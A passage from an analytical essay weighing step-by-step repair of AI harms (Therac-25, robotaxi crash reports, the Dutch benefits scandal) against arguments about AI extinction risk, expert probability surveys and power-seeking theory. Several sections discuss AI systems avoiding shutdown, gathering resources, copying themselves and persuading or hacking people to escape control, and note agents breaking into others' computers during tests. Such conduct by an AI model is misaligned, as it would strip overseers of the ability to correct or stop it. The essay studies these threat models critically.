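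A hospital in Tyler, Texas, found a real cause after two accidents there in March and April 1986. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the machine's operator to repeat what she had typed until the same error message came up. She had selected X-rays by mistake and switched to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Part of the program had missed the correction. As an emergency repair, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap of the key she had used and tape over the contacts underneath.

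Even after this, a different fault gave a patient in Yakima, Washington, a fatal overdose in January 1987. A counter in the program couldn't go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped a check on the turntable whenever the counter was zero. Regulators in both countries then asked hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine until AECL had made permanent changes, including hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

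In 1986 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that less than 1% of problems with medical devices in hospitals were reported to the Food and Drug Administration. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, a duty that had previously fallen on manufacturers.

Both sides of the argument can use this history. Investigators did find specific faults, and the lasting repair was a fairly ordinary piece of hardware. But nineteen months passed between the first known overdose and the last, and AECL was most confident after the repair that didn't work. Its factor of 100,000 was as invented as any number in an argument about extinction, although in this case the next accident showed that the number was wrong.

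### Crash reports

The American government began collecting detailed reports on automated cars while they were still fairly rare. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the thirty seconds before impact. It covers automated driving systems, which aim to do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. For both, companies must report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves hitting a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow, and many that only damage property.

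The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2026) calls this the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains why the agency's older system was inadequate. Manufacturers reported only once a quarter, they could leave out a death if nobody had alleged a defect, and the reports didn't identify vehicles with automation.

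Sierra Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, counted 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system was on, or about 370 a year. The agency now expects about 5,425 reports of such crashes each year, plus 3,704 for driver assistance, from 106 listed companies. These are estimates of paperwork, and NHTSA considers the driver-assistance figure high. Tesla's total was 14 crashes in February, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). By the autumn it had reached 43 reports, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which its publisher wrote with AI and then edited.

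The reports are supposed to lead to repairs, and two recent cases show how. The first column of cases covers the recall by Avride, a developer of self-driving cars, as described in The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* (2026). The other covers Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, using The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

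| Stage | Avride: unsafe lane changes and failures to stop | Waymo: passing stopped school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | NHTSA identified 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin | Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six |
| Investigation | NHTSA opened a case in May 2026 | NHTSA opened a case in October 2025 |
| Repair | Recall of 223 vehicles in August 2026, with new software due by the end of the month | New software by November 2025 and a recall of over 3,000 vehicles in December |
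| Check | Later crash reports will show whether the software works | NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most violations came after the repair |

Avride's case went from investigation to recall in less than four months, after crashes that had caused one minor injury. Waymo's case is closer to the Therac-25 because the company announced a repair and the problem continued, but this time people outside the company checked the repair. Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board has also opened an investigation.

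Passing a stopped school bus isn't a crash, so the order wouldn't have required Waymo to report it. In Austin, one Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove on while a student was crossing the road. The schools noticed a fault that could have killed a child, and NHTSA began work on it without waiting for a death. The strongest version of the step-by-step approach counts near misses like this as well as injuries.

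A recall binds only the company that made the vehicles, and rulemaking has been slower. NHTSA has mostly revised its crash-reporting order. In 2025 it gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, because its staff often didn't follow up for several days. It stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle. It also ended duplicate reports, which had sometimes confused investigators. This approach fits what Lindblom called muddling through, though collecting less information can also make a problem harder to see.

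### Fences around robots

The record for factory robots is longer. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), the epidemiologist Larry Layne found 41 deaths, between one and two a year. Most involved a stationary robot that struck a worker while operating under its own power, and many happened during maintenance. Layne had to find these deaths by searching written descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot."

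One earlier death shows how such cases influenced safety practice. In July 1984 a robot in Michigan pinned a die-casting worker against a steel pole, and he died five days later. Federal safety researchers investigated and advised factories to put barriers around robots, with gates that stop the machine when opened. The American robot industry published its first safety standard in 1986. Later standards also limited a robot's speed while a worker programs it from close by, and required a handheld switch that stops it if the worker lets go or grips too hard. The international standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, now includes limits on how hard a robot may press against a person when they work without a fence between them.

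These precautions follow closely from how people died. We know of 41 deaths, but it is harder to say how many more people would have died without the fences. Factories installed far more robots over the period, which suggests that each robot became less dangerous, but the robots themselves also improved, which may explain part of the drop in risk.

### Seven years in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal is a harder test, because the harm was widespread and the authorities took years to admit it. The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a program that learned from earlier cases to score applications for risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. As Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were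 not told why an application had scored highly.

Parents who had missed a signature or a small payment could lose the entire benefit and have to repay years of it, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. More than a thousand of their children went into care, although people still dispute how often the debts were the reason.

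The authority had plenty of warnings. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of more than two hundred families, and one of the authority's own lawyers advised it to compensate parents, but it did not act on her advice. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions. In December 2020, seven years after the program came into use, a parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

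Detection took so long partly because the harm was less obvious than a radiation burn or a crashed car. A letter demanding money looks the same whether or not the demand is fair. Parents didn't know that a program had scored them, and few could compare their treatment with anyone else's. Many complained, and some went to court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule that made them repay everything. Officials and judges saw one family at a time, and each looked like a separate case of somebody breaking the rules.

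Investigation was difficult too, because the program was only part of the cause. Officials used it to help choose whom to examine, but the crushing debts came from a harsh reading of the law. The authority also ran fraud investigations that treated whole groups of parents as suspects. If an engineer had removed citizenship from the program in 2014, the families already under investigation would still have owed the money. Repair came late and was incomplete. The government offered parents at least €30,000 each, but this couldn't undo the years some children had spent in care.

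A defender of the step-by-step approach can fairly say that nobody in the Netherlands applied it. The tax authority could have compared how often its program flagged citizens and non-citizens in the first year, and checked how many of the flagged parents had committed fraud. Neither check requires a theory about future machines. But someone would have had to think of them before the scandal, which means worrying about a harm while it is still speculative. The method works much better if people do some of this worrying in advance instead of waiting for victims to prove their case.

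### What a count leaves out

The Dutch case supports the more general objection that people can only repair the harms they can see. A count of harms is more likely to include sudden, physical ones than those that are slow or spread across many people. It also depends on who reports them. NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose vehicles automatically transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so the company with the better records can look more dangerous.

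Companies can also keep crash details from the public by asking NHTSA to treat a crash description as confidential business information. Tesla made this request for four of the eight crashes that AutoGuide describes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that an investigation of redacted federal records identified three more deadly crashes in which Tesla's systems were reportedly on. These crashes were in the government's files, but the public could not easily recognise them.

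The usual reply is that people can widen what they see, most effectively through compulsory reporting. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020 and relies largely on news reports, covers every kind of AI. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. NHTSA expects more than 9,000 first reports a year about driving incidents alone, roughly forty times as many. The two totals measure different things, but a duty to report is largely meant to capture events that rarely make the news, such as a crash with a minor injury. A similar duty for benefit decisions might require agencies to publish how many they reverse on appeal, and for which groups.

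Better reporting still isn't enough to establish how dangerous a system is. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so its totals can't show whether the crash rate is rising. A crash report also isn't always evidence of a fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. The crash count can't show whether a human driver would have done better.

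When companies do publish mileage, rare harms take a long time to measure. AutoGuide reports Tesla's claim that its cars drove 3.11 million miles without a safety monitor between January and mid-October 2026 and injured nobody. If injuries happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in m miles at a rate of r per mile is:

e⁻ʳᵐ

On American roads, about 0.75 people are injured for every million miles of driving. At that rate, an ordinary fleet would have about a 10% chance of driving 3.11 million miles without an injury, as Tesla's did. Tesla's record is therefore encouraging, but it could be due to luck, and the cars kept to low speeds.

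Drivers in the United States average a little over one death per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that it does better. Waymo or Tesla could eventually drive that far, and a regulator could learn a good deal from minor crashes in the meantime. The same method gives no estimate for a kind of harm that has never happened.

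## How far the probabilities can be trusted

There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, so any probability of one is a judgement. Bostrom's Pascal made up his number on the spot when he gave the mugger's promise one chance in 10 quadrillion. AI researchers give far larger probabilities, but if they have no better basis for them, the case for AI risk still shares what bothered Matthews most about the mugger's promise, which is its reliance on a made-up number.

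### What AI researchers answer

The most quoted percentages come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large answers.

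AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

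Opinion changed less than the doubled median suggests. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, already gave a probability of at least 10%. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises just above half. If just over one respondent in a hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the 2024 median for the combined wordings would have stayed below 10%.

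The question sets no end date and covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so a researcher who answers 10% may think extinction itself is much less likely. Other surveys include much smaller harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave many AI risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to qualify, less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

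Small changes in wording can also produce very different answers. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every *occupation*, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. It's hard to see why the researchers' answers about extinction should be less sensitive to wording.

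The estimates also depend on who replies. Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 didn't respond, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Grace and colleagues took steps to limit and measure this kind of bias in the 2023 survey. Still, different groups can give very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among people who attended a Harvard event on the subject, ten times the researchers' 2023 median for a very similar question.

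In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated why experts give such different estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)". He noted that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at practically zero. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 answers, which fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

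The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety theory. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", a central argument for expecting AI systems to seek power, or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit this figure.) Field concludes that AI safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But people who find an argument convincing are more likely to study it. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so we can't tell from the survey whether learning the theory causes the worry or results from it.

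### Specialists and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent months estimating the likelihood of threats to humanity and trying to change each other's minds. About half were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. The others were mostly specialists in particular risks.

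The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. Individual answers ranged from a millionth or less to over a third. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. Because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting what other participants would answer.

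In 2025 the institute scored the short-term questions that had come due. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

The scoring is a good reason to distrust superforecasters on the pace of AI, but we can't tell from it whether 0.38% or 3% is the more accurate estimate of extinction risk. Across all the subjects in the tournament, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The institute also did not find that people who did well on the short-term questions gave systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

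### Three missing foundations

Narayanan and Kapoor, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, criticized all such numbers in a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that there are three ways to justify trusting a probability, and that none of them works for estimates of AI extinction.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases in a reference class, a group of similar events. A car insurer can do this because last year's drivers are a good guide to this year's. For AI, the answer depends on which group one picks. No past invention has wiped out humanity, but quite a few species that shared a habitat with a much cleverer one have died out.

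Researchers can also calculate a probability from a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, even if no similar asteroid ever has, because the laws of motion have passed many other tests. No comparable theory describes how advanced AI systems will behave or how societies will respond to them.

That leaves personal judgement, which can be useful if the person has a good record. But a record on elections and oil prices, where the odds are usually moderate, shows little about skill with very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unusual disasters whose true chance is only 0.1%. Probably none of them will happen, but that hardly counts against the forecaster, because there would be a 37% chance of seeing none even if 1% were right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It would take about 300 such forecasts without a disaster to make 1%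 look doubtful, and nobody has that many scored forecasts about threats to human survival.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments shouldn't base policy on these percentages, particularly policies that restrict people's freedom. Their case is strong against anyone who treats 10% as a measurement. But it doesn't support a tiny probability, because a claim of one in a billion needs a reference class, a theory or a record just as much as a claim of 10% does. Karnofsky's adjustment would shrink a poorly supported estimate, but it also needs a prior, and people disagree about the prior for much the same reasons they disagree about the estimate.

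### Acting without a number

Defenders of the percentages reply that nobody can avoid them. A government has to decide whether to spend money on AI safety, and either choice makes sense only for some range of probabilities.

Take the American government again, with its citizens' lives valued at $3.4 quadrillion in all. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk of extinction, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, the spending is worthwhile when the risk is above:

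$1 billion ÷ (1% × $3.4 quadrillion) ≈ 1 in 34,000

A government that refuses to spend the money may be acting as though the risk were lower than that, or it may accept a 10% risk and doubt that the money would achieve anything. Its refusal puts an upper limit on its estimate of the risk multiplied by its estimate of how much the money would help, but doesn't reveal either estimate alone. The reply therefore shows that people can't avoid making a judgement, but it doesn't make their judgement more accurate.

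It also works less well when one policy is good across almost the whole range of probabilities. Better monitoring of new diseases may be worth having whether the AI risk is 10% or zero, so a minister can fund it without settling the question. But a ban on training more powerful systems has large drawbacks, and whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on the probability.

Even a made-up percentage has one clear advantage over words, which is that it lets people see where they disagree. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to report a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ran from about 20% to 80%.

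### When forecasters expect too little

The other reply is that forecasters keep underestimating AI, so we should raise their estimates of the danger. There is good evidence for the first claim. Besides the tournament results, the year by which surveyed AI researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' forecasts still fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies.

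But the risk of extinction is the chance that people build a dangerously capable system multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if they do. Faster progress mainly affects the first number. Suppose a superforecaster had thought there was a 40% chance of such a system by 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction if it arrived. The total is 0.4%, close to the tournament's median. If the superforecaster became certain that the system would arrive, the total would rise only to 1%. To reach 10%, the chance of extinction if the system arrives would also have to rise tenfold, and a gold medal in mathematics is not much evidence for that.

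Faster progress also leaves less time to make systems safe. That could raise the second number considerably, depending on how hard the problem is. If it needs thirty years of work and we have only ten, the shortfall may be fatal, but if it needs three, the lost time hardly matters. The record of underestimation should therefore make people less confident in very low figures, but it can't replace an argument that capable systems would be dangerous.

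### Why a capable system might seek power

The best-known argument of that kind relies on instrumental convergence. This is the thesis that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for almost any final goal, so capable systems with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. For example, a robot can't deliver a parcel if somebody switches it off, and it could deliver parcels more reliably with more energy, money and control over the traffic. A system that proves theorems or sells insurance would also do better if it stayed on and had more resources. If many such systems pursue power hard enough, people could lose it for good.

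The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* calculates the probability of catastrophe by 2070. It splits the path to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People are able to build powerful AI systems that can plan and act | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
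| Systems with the intended goals are much harder to build than faulty ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the faulty systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities in the table multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The breakdown makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the total is no more reliable than the inputs. Halving the 40%, 65% and 40% in the middle of the table cuts the total to 0.6%, and raising them to 60%, 80% and 60% increases it to 14%. It would be hard to show that either set is unreasonable.

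Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges those middle steps. He points out that the thesis conflates several claims. Power may be useful for most goals, but it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many things he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Many people who want more power also don't want to rule the world. An existential catastrophe would require AI systems to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

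Defenders answer that training can easily produce goals nobody intended. Researchers rewarded a simulated gardener for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system learned to open chests with keys in a game, but when researchers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue, but replies that these were very simple systems and that their mistakes were far smaller in scale than disempowering humanity. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible reasons.

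That test shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but not what a system will do when it works alone on a long task. In 2026, several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Thorstad is more convincing when he says that the step from small errors to disempowering humanity needs a separate argument.

### Counting possible goals

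In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues used a mathematical proof to try to show why an AI system might avoid being shut down. They considered agents that move between states and receive a reward in each. In a simplified example, a system can either let people shut it down or enter a room with two exits, and it stays permanently in whichever end state it reaches. The three end states, shutdown and the two exits, are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. Shutdown is worth the most in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, a system that cares enough about later rewards does better by entering the room.

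Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as, roughly, the average of the best results a system could get from there:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward from the best plan starting at s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The average is over the possible ways of assigning rewards. In the example, shutdown has a power of 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The room has a power of about 2.67, because the system can choose the better of its two exits. If the room had 99 exits, shutdown would be best in one case in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this, and conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

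Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but he objects that "power" here only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. A system whose goal is to save whales will also seek power in this sense. Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of disempowering humanity.

He then shows how easily the counting can give the opposite answer. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the system counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 99 states and the room still has two exits, the best state is in Dreamland in 98% of cases, so by the same reasoning most AI systems would choose to go there. A sensible system would probably see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and give them similar values, but then the number of states doesn't matter, and the original argument depended on that number.

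Developers don't pick goals at random either. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. Three of the four options are crimes, but this doesn't give him a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign values to the options at random.

These objections defeat the inference from "most possible goals" to "probably", but a defender doesn't need to count possible goals. Companies train AI systems to finish long and difficult tasks, and a system that finds extra resources or gets around an obstacle will often score better, so training could encourage power-seeking directly. Experiments are needed to determine whether this effect is strong enough to matter and whether other training cancels it.

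Besides power-seeking, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also considers deliberate misuse, unsafe competition between companies and a gradual handover of decisions to machines as routes to catastrophe. But it sets a demanding standard for any claim about extinction. Because people live in many different places and can adapt, anyone making such a claim has to explain why every attempt to stop the process would fail and why no group would survive. Evidence for one step isn't evidence for the whole chain. The paper gives no probability.

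### The dispute over "more than 10%"

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed that AI could kill everyone. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger was speaking for himself, and later added that the risk from current models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

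In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) called Hubinger's 10% estimate "wildly irresponsible". He argued that the public assumes a figure from a company's head of alignment is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID could draw on earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms, he said, but Hubinger had no data or model behind his figure. Gold also complained that Hubinger had graduated only in 2019, which is a poor argument because forty years of experience wouldn't have let anyone observe an extinction either. Gold's main point is much the same as Narayanan and Kapoor's, and he accepts that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them.

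The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* that even if machines were superintelligent and tried to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every last human, and he had never seen anyone explain this well. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, said that people were assigning probabilities to something they had no framework for, although it allowed that extinction might be "a very real risk".

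Others in the field backed the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all* (2026) gives two higher figures, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

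These figures are hard to compare directly because they cover different periods. The last column of the table puts them on one scale by spreading each estimate evenly over its period, although real risk wouldn't be even.

| Source | Estimate of extinction | Period and conditions | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | By 2100 | 0.005% |
| Median AI specialist, 2022 | 3% | By 2100 | 0.04% |
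| Hubinger | More than 10% | Within ten years | More than 1% |
| Irving | About 50% | No date given | Unknown |
| Williams | 70% | Within three years, with no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 33% |

Hubinger's figure is over two hundred times the superforecasters' on this scale, and Williams's is over thirty times Hubinger's. At least some of these people must be badly wrong. It is also unclear how many others inside the companies agree with them. Nanda and Irving gave their figures in filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it recruited through its own contacts and ended up with too many people from safety teams.

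The most useful part of Hubinger's post may be his statement that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He is well placed to know that, and other researchers can examine the company's methods and disagree. The mugger gives Pascal much less evidence than this. But Hubinger's statement supports only the claim that a future system might be hard to control, which is one step toward extinction. His 10% estimate also depends on how soon such a system arrives and what it then does, and he has no special knowledge of either.

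### What would change a careful estimate

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, 22 people in two groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

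Bayes' rule explains part of this. Suppose testers get a result that is five times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. The worried group should then raise its estimate from 20% to about 56%, but the sceptics should raise theirs only from 0.12% to 0.6%. The sceptics would need several such results, each independent of the others, to reach 10%.

Evidence for the weakest steps in the argument should raise an estimate most. A system that gathered resources or resisted shutdown in many different settings, without being instructed or rewarded to do so, would answer much of Thorstad's criticism, especially if further training failed to remove the behaviour. Cheating on a test is weaker evidence, because a system can do that without a general tendency to seek power. Machines that could run power stations and chip factories without human help would be another worrying sign,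 because until they exist, a system that killed everyone would also destroy its own supply of electricity and chips.

Some experiments could raise or lower Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the difficulty of building safe systems. For example, one team can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another team to find it. The estimate should fall if the auditors reliably succeed, even with models more capable than the tools they use, and rise if they keep missing the goal. Real incidents can also inform the estimate when investigators record how long people took to notice the problem and whether their first attempt to stop it worked.

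Other news deserves less weight than it usually gets. A record score in mathematics, for example, mostly bears on whether powerful systems are possible. Repeated risk estimates may not be independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median of 10%, the same as the latest human survey, but the models had probably been trained on published polls.

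Even survival is weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction over the next decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, their confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to 47%.

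## Whether repairing small harms prepares for large ones

People could learn much more from a decade of small accidents than from simply having survived the decade, but only if a catastrophe would have the same causes as the accidents. Anyone who hopes the step-by-step approach will protect humanity is assuming that it would.

If the assumption holds, early repair does a lot of good. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden fault in an AI system causes a hundred small failures for every catastrophic one, in random order. If engineers find and remove the fault after n failures, the chance that none of those failures was the catastrophe is:

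(100/101)ⁿ

The chance that people find the fault before a large failure is 99% if they need to see only one small failure, about 91% if they need ten, and 50% if they need seventy. The calculation assumes that small and large failures have a common cause, that people notice the small ones, and that the system doesn't become more dangerous in the meantime. Critics dispute all three assumptions.

### Chances to stop

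The psychologist Steven Pinker answered the idea of an all-powerful, malevolent computer with "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues quote this as the most succinct version of what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, lose control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and then fail to switch it off. They could step in at any of these points.

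Blake Richards and three colleagues made a longer case in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have a reason to keep humanity alive until machines could do all of that work. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk himself, mainly from malicious people using AI.)

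Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would help. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into computer systems, and copy itself widely before anyone tried to switch it off. They have more hope for the decision not to build it. But people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

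The objection to the later checkpoints assumes a system that already has all these abilities. If the abilities arrive gradually, weaker systems may try the same things and fail, and people can see from those failures that they have reached a checkpoint. Still, the argument proves only that people would be able to intervene, not that they would prevent the harm.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument that AI can destroy humanity only with the help of familiar human failings, such as carelessness, overconfidence and poor regulation. According to this argument, we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so we have little need to plan for a takeover by machines. They reply that nobody can tell which failings matter most without studying the extreme cases. They add that the claim is true but useless if every technological disaster counts as a human failing.

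They do accept that addressing these failings would reduce many serious risks, and this seems the most plausible way that repairing specialised systems could help with more powerful ones. For example, an AI company needs the same habit as a hospital that learns to take a burned patient's complaint seriously, even though the hospital has learned nothing about superintelligence.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

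How much the repairs help also depends on what the catastrophe would be like. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one. The decisive kind is a sudden event, usually caused by a single superintelligence. In the standard example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the resources people need to live. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms from AI weaken the institutions that help a society recover from trouble, until a shock the society would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

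Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, after several harms have built up, none of which would have ended civilisation alone. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch everyone. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

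If this is the danger, repairing small harms reduces it directly, because each repair leaves society better able to cope with the next shock. But the harms in Kasirzadeh's story do most of their damage in combination, and an agency that deals with only one of them may not notice them combining. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This would be difficult, since Dutch officials who looked at one family at a time missed a pattern even within a single benefit scheme. For sudden catastrophes, she recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons.

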